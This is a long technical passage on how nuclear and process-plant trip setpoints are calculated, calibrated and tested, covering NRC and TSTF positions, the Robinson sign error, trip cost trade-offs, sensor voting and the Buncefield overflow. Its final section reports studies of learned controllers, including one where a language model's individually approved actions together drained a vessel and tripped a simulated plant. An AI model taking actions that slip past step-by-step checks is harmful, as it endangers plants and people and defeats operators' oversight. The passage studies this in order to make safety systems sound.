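1 ÷ √(1/1² + 1/0.75²) = 0.6 percent

The combined estimate is more accurate than either estimate alone. But if both errors have the same cause and always move together, the same weighting gives an error of 0.84 percent, which is larger than the better instrument's own error. Data reconciliation therefore needs the same kind of evidence about shared errors as EVS 2010 does. However, an engineer can test a flow meter against a known flow, but nobody can set up a known margin to dry-out in a working reactor.

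### What the regulator needs to see

An operator that uses plant-specific analysis to justify a less cautious setpoint should first state which accidents its claimed success rate covers. For the overpower trip, it should state whether the 95 percent applies to each flux shape or to a weighted average across shapes, and how it chose any weights. If the regulator doesn't require this, it may approve a setpoint that fails regularly in one operating condition.

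The operator also needs evidence for the size of each error and for how strongly the errors are correlated. It can't just assume that large values are conservative. O'Hagan wanted evidence that the assumed code errors were very unlikely to exceed the true ones, and tests using assumed errors that were deliberately slightly wrong. A regulator can ask for the same with any method that combines maxima and minima, because intuition about which direction is cautious is unreliable for such methods.

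The method then has to work on simulated plants for which the right answer is known. These tests should use the plant's own specifications and the same amount of data the operator has, because EVS 2010 behaved differently with 100 samples than with 500. O'Hagan recommended that the regulator develop a standard set of tests with clear criteria for passing. Fixing the criteria in advance would stop an operator from trying several versions of a method and submitting the one that gives the highest setpoint.

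Approval should also depend on continued checks of the plant and an agreed response if the data stop matching the analysis. A bounding value can remain valid even when the plant changes considerably and nobody notices. Once an operator replaces it with a realistic estimate, a few years of ageing may use up the margin, so the operator has to be ready to lower the setpoint again.

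## How do operators know that a setpoint still holds?

A setpoint calculation includes a forecast of how far the instrument will drift. The engineers in the mPower example allowed 13.75 psi for drift. If the transmitter actually drifts by 30 psi between calibrations, they left too little room below the analytical limit. Technicians check the forecast by testing each channel at intervals and comparing how far its setpoint has moved with what the engineers expected.

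### A calibration test

GE-Hitachi's *GEH Methodology for Implementing TSTF-493 Revision 4* (2011) describes the usual procedure at boiling-water reactors. A technician bypasses the channel, replaces the process signal with one from a calibrated source, and finds the input at which the channel trips, called the as-found setpoint. The technician has to record this value before making any adjustment, because afterward the drift can no longer be measured. The technician then resets the channel if necessary and records the as-left setpoint. Plants typically test the electronic trip unit every 3 months and the whole channel, including the transmitter, every 18 to 24 months.

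For the mPower channel, Babcock & Wilcox puts two bands around the nominal trip setpoint of 960.6 psig. The technician must leave the setpoint within 5.5 psi of that value. The as-found tolerance, which is the most that the setpoint should move if the instrument is healthy, is 15.1 psi either way. It combines the errors that can show up in a calibration:

as-found tolerance = √(2.75² + 13.75² + 5.50² + 0.69² + 1.10²) = 15.1 psi

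These are five of the seven allowances from the setpoint calculation. The large environmental term is missing because the test takes place in ordinary conditions. The upper edge of the band, 975.7 psig, is also the allowable value, the least cautious as-found setpoint at which the channel still counts as operable. Babcock & Wilcox distinguishes four results:

| As-found setpoint (psig) | Status of the channel | Action |
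|---|---|---|
| 955.1 to 966.1 (within the as-left band) | Operable | Record the result |
| 945.5 to 955.1, or 966.1 to 975.7 (outside the as-left band, within the as-found band) | Operable | Recalibrate |
| Below 945.5 (outside the as-found band on the cautious side) | Inoperable | Recalibrate and evaluate the channel |
| Above 975.7 (past the allowable value) | Inoperable | Recalibrate and evaluate the channel |

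An inoperable channel may still have protected the plant. A setpoint found at 980 psig is well below the limiting trip setpoint of 1015.6 psig and 67 psi below the analytical limit. But the instrument's setpoint has moved further than the error analysis predicts, so the engineers no longer have good reason to trust the other figures in that analysis.

The Babcock & Wilcox report is inconsistent about how to classify a channel whose setpoint is below 945.5 psig. Its table lists the channel as inoperable, but elsewhere the report calls a channel "operable, but degraded" if it is outside the as-found tolerance and has not passed the allowable value. The difference matters because an inoperable channel can require the plant to take remedial steps set out in its licence.

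Engineers also have to choose which value to measure the change from. Suppose a technician left the mPower setpoint at 956 psig and the next test finds it at 975. It has moved 19 psi, which is too much, but it is only 14.4 psi from the nominal value, so it would pass a test against that value. If the technician had left it at 966 and the next test found it at 976.5, it would fail the same test after moving only 10.5 psi. In the 2015 draft guide, NRC staff therefore preferred to measure from the previous as-left setpoint. They would accept the nominal value under certain conditions, including an as-left tolerance smaller than the as-found tolerance, but warned that using it could produce many more false alarms.

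### Why a wide tolerance is unsafe

Overstating an instrument's error is cautious when placing a setpoint but unsafe when testing one, as noted in the ISA footnote on drift. If the mPower engineers doubled their drift allowance to 27.5 psi, the limiting trip setpoint would fall by 8 psi, which would give the plant a little more protection. But the as-found tolerance would grow from 15.1 to 28.2 psi, so an instrument could drift further and still pass the test.

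Suppose that a fault shifts the setpoint by 25 psi on top of the ordinary scatter. A test would catch the fault about 90 percent of the time with the original tolerance, but about 34 percent of the time with the wider one. When the test missed the fault, the technician would reset the transmitter and put it back into service.

Calibration records raise the same problem because they mix drift with gauge errors and temperature changes. An engineer who treats the whole change as drift will overestimate the drift. NRC staff accepted this overestimate in the total loop uncertainty but wanted a justification before anyone used it to set the as-found tolerance. Similarly, they thought an operator who fits a more accurate transmitter may leave the setpoint where it is but should tighten the as-found tolerance or explain why that is unnecessary.

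A tolerance can also be too narrow. In the draft, the staff wanted a band that contains 95 percent of the changes expected of a healthy instrument, so 5 percent of tests on healthy instruments give a false alarm. A plant that tests 20 healthy channels then has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The staff considered these false alarms a reasonable tradeoff for detecting faults.

They also let operators accept an occasional result outside the band, as long as the deviation was not very large or part of a pattern. A healthy channel should rarely break either condition. If successive tests are independent, it should fail twice in a row only once in 400 pairs of tests. If the changes follow a bell curve, a shift of twice the tolerance should occur less than once in 10,000 tests. A fault or a mistake in the error analysis would explain either result much better than chance would.

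### Shifts in the cautious direction

A high-pressure channel found at 940 psig would have tripped early. NRC staff still wanted operators to investigate it rather than just reset it, as they would a channel found at 981 psig. A shift of 20 psi is unexpected in either direction, and until operators find the cause, they can't know whether the next shift will be in the same direction.

Whether a shift is in the safe direction also depends on which trip the transmitter serves. A transmitter that reads 20 psi high causes an early trip when pressure rises, but the same fault in another transmitter of that model would delay a trip on low pressure. Investigating a shift that only causes early trips may therefore uncover the same fault in a transmitter where it is harmful.

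### The NRC's 2006 position

For years many American operators did not test for this. The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that drafts standard licence wording, noted that many licensees used the allowable value as their as-found limit. If the setpoint had not passed that value, they considered the channel operable. This check ignores every shift in the cautious direction and can miss large shifts in the other direction.

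How much the test misses depends on how the allowable value is calculated. Babcock & Wilcox starts at the nominal trip setpoint and adds the as-found tolerance. GE-Hitachi starts at the analytical limit and subtracts all the instrument errors except drift. With the mPower figures, GE-Hitachi's method would put the allowable value at about 1018.8 psig, 58 psi above the nominal setpoint, so a transmitter could drift by four times its allowance and still pass. The analytical limit would probably still be protected on the day of the test, but the operator would have returned a failing instrument to service for another 18 or 24 months.

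In a reply to an industry letter of March 2005, NRC staff wrote that tests had to show an instrument was performing within its expected range. They held that § 50.36 required this because an operator has to know whether the protection system can still function. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, commented on a draft of the new position, and NRC (2006) responded in a letter of 17 August. A week later the agency issued the final version as RIS 2006-17 (NRC, *Regulatory Issue Summaries*).

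According to the NRC's 2021 guide, RIS 2006-17 replaces the allowable value with a two-sided as-found tolerance as the benchmark for judging a channel. If the setpoint is outside this tolerance, the operator must immediately evaluate whether the channel is working as expected, before returning it to service.

TSTF turned this into licence wording in TSTF-493 (fourth revision, May 2010), which adds two notes to the test requirements for certain trips. One requires the evaluation when a setpoint is outside the as-found tolerance. The other requires the technician to reset the setpoint within the as-left tolerance or declare the channel inoperable. A channel that is outside the as-found tolerance but has not passed the allowable value is operable but degraded. It can go back into service if it is working properly and the operator expects it to pass the next test. This agrees with Babcock & Wilcox's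 text but not its table.

TSTF-493 also discourages large tolerances. It accepts an as-left tolerance no larger than the combined reference accuracy and test equipment error, including the error in reading the equipment. For the mPower transmitter that is about 2.8 psi, roughly half of Babcock & Wilcox's 5.5 psi. It allows other methods if the resulting as-found tolerance is still small enough to detect abnormal behaviour. The mPower as-found tolerance would shrink only from 15.1 to 14.0 psi, because drift accounts for most of it.

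Under one option in TSTF-493, an operator can move the setpoint values from the licence to a setpoint control programme. Once the NRC has approved the programme and its calculation method, the operator can revise setpoints without applying for a licence amendment each time.

### Longer intervals and continuous monitoring

Calibration takes time and takes a channel out of service, so operators prefer to do it during refuelling. When plants moved from 18-month to 24-month fuel cycles, they had to show that their instruments could go six months longer without adjustment. The NRC's Generic Letter 91-04, of April 1991, described acceptable ways to show this using past as-found and as-left records.

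The 2015 NRC draft assumed that drift grows in proportion to time, not to its square root, unless plant or industry records supported another method. Suppose that the mPower drift allowance covered 18 months and the operator wanted to extend it to 24. Drift would rise from 13.75 to 18.3 psi and the total loop uncertainty from 31.4 to 33.6 psi. The limiting trip setpoint would move by only 2.2 psi, but the as-found tolerance would widen from 15.1 to 19.4 psi, making faults harder to detect. A fault that could begin at any time would also go unnoticed for 12 months on average instead of 9, and the setpoint calculation does not account for this longer delay.

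Continuous online monitoring could shorten that wait. A computer compares the readings of redundant transmitters while the plant is running and flags any that differ from the rest, so technicians can calibrate those. If one of four transmitters drifts upwards by 12 psi, it will read 9 psi above the average of the four, because its error raises the average by 3 psi.

If all four transmitters drift upwards by 12 psi, they still agree, and the computer comparing them detects no fault. A plant could guard against this by calibrating one of the four by hand at each refuelling. Steady operation also tests the transmitters at only one pressure. The mPower transmitters would normally read no more than 892 psig, and their agreement there doesn't prove that they are accurate at 960.6 psig. Comparison can therefore reduce the number of calibrations but can't replace all of them. The NRC's 2021 guide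 still covers periodic tests and does not discuss continuous monitoring as a substitute.

### A reversed sign at Robinson

All these tests depend on a correctly written acceptance criterion. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, Duke Energy wanted the licence to include a protective function that keeps a steam generator, the vessel where water boils to drive the turbine, from overfilling by stopping the flow of water into it. The function trips when the water level reaches 75 percent of the instrument's span. The as-found tolerance for the trip device is 1.16 percent, so the allowable value is 76.16 percent.

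Basta (2023), in *Supplemental Information Regarding Addition of Feedwater Isolation on Steam Generator Level High-High*, a letter from the plant's site vice president to the NRC, sets out what happened next. In its licence request of September 2022, Duke wrote:

allowable value ≤ 76.16 percent

The supporting calculation, which Duke sent to the NRC in February 2023, had:

allowable value ≥ 76.16 percent

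Taken literally as a test criterion, this would pass a channel found at 90 percent and fail one found at exactly 75 percent, the correct setting. Duke corrected the sign in the next revision of the calculation and clarified the explanation in the one after that. According to the revision history, the licence request was already correct and no other document was affected.

The numbers were the same in both versions of the test criterion, so calibration data could not have exposed the reversed sign, and a larger allowance would not have helped. Duke's total loop uncertainty for this trip is 16.29 percent of span, of which 14.24 percent is fixed bias, mostly because conditions inside the vessel distort the level reading. Duke reduces the random part with a one-sided multiplier, the practice that Head defended, but this saves only 0.44 percent. Duke uses these calculations to place the setpoint,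 but the reversed sign could let it drift far from that value without anyone having to act.

The revised calculation that Basta enclosed still contains smaller errors. A note on the corrected page adds the total loop uncertainty to the analytical limit to get the limit for a rising setpoint, while the previous page subtracts it. The note is right only if the uncertainty is treated as a negative number. Duke also calculates the allowable value for a low-level alarm, which warns operators but does not trip anything. The alarm is set at 35 percent and has a limit of 30 percent, but Duke appears to have started from the limit instead of the setting. The result is 28.84 percent, which is below the limit.

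An engineer can catch such errors without statistics by checking that the intended setpoint passes its own test and that the limit it protects fails. With the reversed sign, the 75 percent setpoint fails and the 97 percent analytical limit passes. For the low-level alarm, the 35 percent setting passes, but so does the 30 percent limit.

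## How are needless trips weighed against missed ones?

A channel that passes every calibration test can still shut down a plant that is in no danger. A pressure swing may cross the setpoint, or a failed part may send a false signal. So far, these spurious trips have come up mainly as the reason operators want operating margin. But they also carry a safety risk, which engineers have to weigh against the danger of tripping too late or not at all.

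### What a needless trip costs

When a reactor trips at full power, the core keeps producing some heat, and equipment that was idle a minute earlier may have to remove it. Thick metal parts cool unevenly, which strains them. If a pump or valve then fails, a needless trip can become a real accident. Engineers therefore reviewed every unexpected reactor trip during power operation for Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events* and noted whether other risk-significant events occurred with it. The NRC uses the resulting frequencies in its risk-informed regulation, and the laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) gives them for 1988 to 2022. The NRC also tracks unplanned trips as a performance indicator for each plant and separately counts those that had complications.

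Frequent false trips also lead staff to distrust the channel that causes them. Staff may then bypass the channel or move its setpoint further from normal operation, which leaves the plant less protected when the danger is real.

American reactors don't trip often. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an industry website's tally of NRC data, gives an average of 41 trips a year over the last five full years, or one per reactor every 2.3 years with about 94 reactors. It lists 19 so far in 2026. Operators started 315 of the 779 trips since 2011 by hand. Automatic trips alone have averaged about 29 a year, compared with roughly 50 in fiscal 2007, when the country had about 104 reactors according to the NRC. Ontario Power Generation's *2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025) gives the median for its peers as 0.31 automatic trips per 7,000 hours, measured over two years. At least a quarter of those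 peers had none.

All these figures include necessary trips, so the number of spurious trips must be lower. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* counts unplanned rapid shutdowns in response to an unexpected issue, whether or not the plant was in danger.

According to NukeWorker, a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power after a trip. If every trip eliminated 11 full days of output, trips would reduce the American fleet's annual production by about 1.3 percent. But the IAEA reports that unplanned losses of all kinds at American reactors were 0.8 percent for 2022 to 2024, so the typical loss per trip is probably well under 11 days. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million for each day it is shut down.

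### A rule for deciding when to trip

Suppose the readings imply a probability p that the plant is in danger. Let C be the cost of a needless trip, and M the additional cost of missing a necessary one. Then:

expected cost of tripping = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of not tripping = p × M

Tripping is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which can be rearranged as:

trip when p > C ÷ (C + M)

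If a needless trip costs $1 million, or one day of output, and a missed one costs $1 billion, tripping is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. At that threshold, a plant could have a thousand needless trips for every necessary one and still break even. If a needless trip costs ten days of output instead, the threshold rises to about 1 percent.

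C should also include the chance that the trip itself starts an accident. If that chance is q, and the accident would do as much harm as a missed trip, it adds q × M to C. As M grows, the threshold levels off at about q instead of falling to zero. Tripping therefore makes no sense when the chance that the plant is already in danger is below q, however severe the accident would be.

To get a setpoint from the rule, an engineer also has to know how common danger is and how readings are distributed with and without it. For the pressurised-water reactor with a nominal trip setpoint of 164 bar, suppose that normal readings follow a bell curve around 155 bar with a standard deviation of 1 bar. Suppose also that one reading in a million comes from a dangerous rise in pressure, and that these readings are spread evenly between 155 and 175 bar. The probability of danger then reaches 0.1 percent at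 about 159 bar. Making M ten times larger lowers the answer by only 0.6 bar, because normal readings become rare so quickly above 158 bar. A rough estimate of M is therefore enough here, but the engineer needs to know the shape of the upper tail of normal readings accurately.

The resulting threshold is about 5 bar below the nominal setpoint because the rule is applied to each reading as if it were the last chance to trip. At 159 bar, the control system may still bring the pressure down, and if it fails, the channel can still trip in time at 164 bar. Waiting adds little risk until the pressure nears the analytical limit. By then, there is little doubt that the plant is in danger, unless the instrument has failed.

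### Why nuclear regulators leave out the cost

The outcome test in § 50.36 makes no exception for expensive trips. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may consider cost when it asks for more than adequate protection.

There are also practical reasons. The rule depends on the probability of an accident, and for rare accidents the estimates are poor. The safety analysis doesn't need that probability because it assumes that the accident is already happening. The operator also bears C itself, while much of M would fall on other people. Because the operator would supply most of the figures for C, one that wanted a less cautious setpoint would have a reason to overstate them.

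The consequences of needless trips still enter the argument indirectly, as in Head's case for a one-sided error allowance, which rested partly on avoiding such trips. By his figures, the larger two-sided allowance raises the chance of a needless trip by 8 percentage points each time the plant reaches the top of its normal range, and lowers the chance of a late trip by 0.042 points each time an accident drives the variable to the analytical limit. If a late trip is 1,000 times as bad as a needless one, the two effects balance when the plant reaches the top of its range about five times per accident. A plant that runs close to its setpoint will probably do so far more often, so on this comparison alone Head would be right about such a plant.

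If all four channels share the same error, the larger allowance prevents many more late trips, and the break-even point rises to about 370 visits per accident. It rises further if M is larger, as it could easily be for a reactor.

### From hazard to setpoint in a process plant

Chemical plants and fuel depots often follow IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Engineers using it first decide how reliable a trip must be and later choose its setpoint. They also specify how many spurious trips the plant can accept.

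This example applies the steps to a petrol tank with the size and flow rates of Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London that exploded in 2005. Those figures come from *Buncefield*, the 2011 report by the Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales. The other numbers are invented.

The hazard analysis identifies how the tank could overflow and estimates how often it would. Suppose the level gauge fails during filling once in 10 years, and the operator misses one alarm in 10. Without a trip, the tank would overflow once in 100 years. If the company will tolerate one overflow in 50,000 years, the trip has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed.

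The standard groups such targets into safety integrity levels. For trips that the plant needs no more than about once a year, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Average chance that the trip fails when needed | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
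| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A target of 1 in 500 falls in level 2. But if the alarm gets its signal from the gauge that has failed, the operator will never hear it. Without the trip, the tank would then overflow once in 10 years, so the trip must fail on no more than 1 demand in 5,000, which is level 3.

Engineers next consider the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the accident if the safety system does not act. The trip has to detect the problem and finish acting within that time. To choose the setpoint, engineers need to know how much of that time remains once the level passes the setpoint.

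Tank 912 held 6,000 cubic metres, and petrol could arrive at 900 cubic metres an hour. If the sensor and valves took 5 minutes to stop the flow, another 75 cubic metres would enter after the level reached the setpoint. With 30 more for measurement error, the setpoint could be no higher than 5,895 cubic metres. An engineer who assumed a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour would set it at 5,924, and at the higher flow the tank could overflow by 29 cubic metres. The reasoning is the same as for a nuclear analytical limit, with flow rate in place of the rate of pressure rise.

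The standard has no equivalent of the 95/95 criterion for measurement error, and a nuclear setpoint calculation does not account for equipment failure. Which omission matters more depends on the setpoint. At the limiting trip setpoint, the 2.5 percent chance of a late trip from measurement error is several times the 0.44 percent chance of failure calculated below for a typical process channel. At mPower's more cautious nominal setpoint, equipment failure is by far the greater danger.

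### The arithmetic of voting

Some failures stop a channel from tripping without giving any sign until the next test. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures. Suppose they occur at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and technicians test the channel once a year, so the interval T is 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any time in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average chance that the channel doesn't work when needed is:

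λT ÷ 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 230

Now suppose the tank has three sensors and the trip acts when any two call for it. The trip then fails if at least two sensors have failed. At time t after the last test, each has failed with probability λt, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3(λt)². Averaged over the year, this is:

(λT)² = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 13,000

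Squaring the single channel's yearly average and multiplying by three would give only 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. That is too low because all three sensors are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test. Technicians can reduce this effect by testing them at different times.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose 5 percent of failures instead have a shared cause that disables all three, such as a blocked common pipe or a calibration mistake repeated on each sensor. The chance that such a failure is present when the trip is needed is:

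0.05 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

This is nearly three times the contribution from independent failures. After a small correction, because only 95 percent of failures are now independent, the total is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The three sensors now miss the level 3 target of 1 in 5,000, which they would have met if they were independent. Tripping on a signal from any one of the three would almost eliminate the independent part but leave the total at about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, still slightly above the target. Testing every six months instead would lower the total to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. These figures cover only the sensors, and the complete trip also needs working logic and valves.

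Voting also affects spurious trips. Suppose each sensor sends a false trip signal once in 100,000 hours, about every 11 years. Technicians notice a false signal immediately and repair the sensor within 24 hours. With a 5 percent shared cause for both kinds of failure, the common arrangements compare as follows:

| Sensors that must call for a trip | Chance of failing when needed | Average time between spurious trips |
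|---|---|---|
| The only one | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 11 years |
| Either of two | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 years |
| Both of two | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 230 years |
| Any two of three | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 220 years |

With two sensors, the engineer has to choose whether to guard against missed trips or needless ones. A third sensor makes both rare, but it is one more instrument to buy and test. This is a better trade than moving the setpoint, which reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

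The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 percent. At 10 percent, the shared part would double to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Liu, Ma and Lane, of Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, write that the reliability of digital protection equipment is hard to quantify because operating experience is limited, engineers don't classify failures consistently, and conventional risk models represent dependencies between hardware and software poorly. The shared fraction is likely to be even harder to estimate for several copies of one learned model.

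### The switch at Buncefield

Tank 912 had an automatic trip with a sensible threshold. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and sounded three alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. None of the three alarms sounded, because all of them used its reading. The switch did nothing either. Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck, so a trip would have had plenty of time to work. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:00. More than 40 people were injured, nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

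The switch failed because of a test lever. Technicians raised the lever to check the alarm circuit, then had to return it to the horizontal and padlock it there. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and that version was tested by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, lowering the lever disabled the device. According to the Competent Authority, TAV didn't tell its customers that the padlock mattered. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the disabled position after a test or fall into it.

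The formula for a channel's reliability assumes that a test finds hidden failures and leaves the channel working. At Buncefield, the test could cause a hidden failure, so more frequent tests would not have made the switch reliable. The test checked the circuit only with the lever raised, so a technician who saw the alarm respond had no reason to suspect that the switch would stop working minutes later.

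There was more warning from the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service, a rate of about 50 times a year. A hazard analysis that assumed one failure in ten years would have understated the rate by a factor of about 500, although not every such fault would have led to an overflow. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened.

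The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch. Neither Motherwell nor the site's managers looked at the combined effect of an unreliable gauge and a switch that might not work. The managers had also known in April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept the tank in use until a new switch arrived in July.

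Software might have caught the stuck gauge within minutes by flagging that the level reading wasn't changing while petrol was pouring in. The Competent Authority says later versions of the gauge system could do this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says the installed system already had a function for comparing intended and actual movement, but staff don't appear to have set it up correctly for Tank 912.

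The investigators did not find that anyone disabled the switch because of false trips. But supervisors understood that two of the three pipelines had priority, because the site's operator might have to pay a penalty if it slowed or stopped them. They also used the alarms to manage routine filling, sometimes letting the level rise past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one. In terms of the decision rule, they dealt with C every day but had never seen the kind of accident that M represents.

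A court convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* had already called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside tanks. TAV added a pin to its switch to stop the lever from going below the horizontal.

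## Which assumptions fail when the controller is learned?

TAV could repair its level switch with a pin because engineers could see how the lever worked and when it would fail. But a learned controller's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers in a neural network, which are set by training on data or simulation. Engineers usually can't tell from those numbers which inputs will produce a bad output.

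The justification for a setpoint assumes that measurement errors are usually small and follow a stable distribution, that redundant channels mostly fail independently, and that calibration reveals when an instrument is going wrong. These assumptions suit a pressure transmitter. Engineers also assume that nothing in the plant steers the process towards the trip threshold. How much a learned model weakens this justification depends on what the model is used for.

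### Three jobs for a learned model

A learned model can control the plant with a conventional trip as backup. Engineers have studied neural-network control of reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). A model can also estimate a quantity that a trip needs but no instrument measures, such as the margin to dry-out in a CANDU reactor. Or it can decide when to trip based on many readings together, without requiring any single variable to cross a threshold.

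| Job of the model | What engineers have to justify again | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the plant | The plant's condition when an accident starts, how fast the accident can develop, how often the plant needs the trip | Instrument errors, the setpoint calculation, calibration |
| Estimates a quantity for a trip | The error allowance, independence between channels, periodic tests | The safety limit, the comparison with a setpoint |
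| Decides when to trip | Everything between the safety limit and the shutdown signal | The safety limit, the equipment that carries out the shutdown |

Using a learned model to run the plant affects the justification for the threshold least, because the analyst already assumes that the control system has failed or made matters worse. But the analyst still has to know how much worse the controller could make them. If a learned controller could combine heaters, sprays and valves in a way that raised the pressure at 8 bar per second instead of 5, the analyst would have to lower the analytical limit in the earlier example from 168 bar to 162 or less. Analysts usually find such cases by asking what happens when each part of a controller fails, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts that fail in known ways.

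### Errors from a changing population

*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) trained neural networks to control a simulated pressurised-water reactor while its output followed grid demand. The networks learned to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They adjusted the boron in the coolant and had to keep the power balance between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of a reference value.

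The researchers trained each of four network designs 20 times with different random seeds. On 500 new 48-hour runs from the same generator as the training data, the networks stayed within the limit for the whole run 94 to 97 percent of the time on average. They did so in only 10 to 26 percent of another 175 runs, in which demand abruptly changed direction, which never happened in their training data. The slower controller stayed within the limit in all 175 because the researchers had kept only runs that it could handle.

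On the familiar runs alone, a network with the best design's average score would pass about 487 of 500, enough to meet a 95/95 criterion. The calculation is valid only for runs like those in the test.

Transmitters also behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, so setpoint calculations include an environmental allowance. But the manufacturer knows roughly what disturbs a transmitter, such as heat, humidity, radiation and vibration, and can test each one. Nobody has a similar list for a neural network. The harsh environments in a qualification test wouldn't include a reversal in demand, which is an ordinary event on a grid. The plant changes too. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) points to gradual heating and mechanical wear, and describes leaving the training conditions as "not an edge case but an expectation" in physical systems.

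A learned model can also cause conditions to depart from its training data. In *Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (2026), planning software used learned models to choose where unmanned boats should measure an oil spill. In the training data, typically 22 percent of measurements lay on the spill. One planner took about half of its measurements there when a neural network guided it. A group of neural networks that reconstructed the spill from those measurements made errors of 0.107 to 0.136 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.066 when a simpler statistical model guided the planner. Similarly, if a plant's controller acted on an estimate that also fed a trip, it could make the estimate less accurate by moving the plant to conditions where the estimate looked favourable or informative.

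### Errors that are not always small

A setpoint calculation describes ordinary errors with a bell curve and leaves gross failures, such as a dead transmitter, to a separate reliability analysis. With a learned estimator, the same error distribution can include both. Suppose the estimator's error is under 5 psi in 999 situations out of 1,000, but it reads 200 psi too low in the other one. It easily meets the 95/95 criterion, and 59 random tests would miss the bad case 94 percent of the time. The error disappears when the situation passes, so a technician who checked the estimator afterward would find nothing wrong. If the bad case is an accident, the 1 in 1,000 figure also understates the risk, because the estimator would fail nearly every time it was needed.

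The reactor experiment gives some idea of how much errors can grow when the demand pattern is unfamiliar. On runs where even the slower controller exceeded the limit, the networks exceeded it by 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as that controller when the pattern was familiar, and by 10 to 24 times as much when demand suddenly reversed. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), an earlier paper on the same kind of controller, reported that most violations were relatively small, but it tested only familiar patterns.

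An attacker may also choose the input deliberately. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, warns that a learned policy may fail catastrophically after small changes to its task or under adversarial perturbations, which are input changes selected to cause the most harm. An attacker could delay a conventional trip too, but delaying it by 50 psi would require falsifying the pressure reading by 50 psi. With a learned model, a much smaller change might cause the same delay. A bell curve doesn't describe these errors because the attacker doesn't choose them at random.

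In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models change the targets of a simulated chemical plant's control loops and switch on prepared controls, but left the plant's automatic trips in place. Without a model, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes. With a model, it tripped in 3 of 156 episodes across four configurations of three models.

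In one of those three episodes, the pressure was normal and the disturbance would have corrected itself. The model GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults and began to intervene. Each action passed the automatic checks, which assessed actions one at a time, but together the actions drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Bounding the error of each action therefore does not bound the combined effect of a series of actions.

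### Do separate models fail separately?

Running identical copies of a network protects only against a computer breaking, not against the network's mistakes, because every copy returns the same answer to the same inputs. Using an idea software engineers had decades ago, a plant could instead train several models separately, on different data or with different designs, and let them vote.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at two universities to write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed in those million tests, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time.

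Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on fewer than 130. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About one in five individual failures occurred on a test that another program also failed, compared with little more than one in a hundred if failures had been independent.

The shared faults came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper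 claimed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they were useless.

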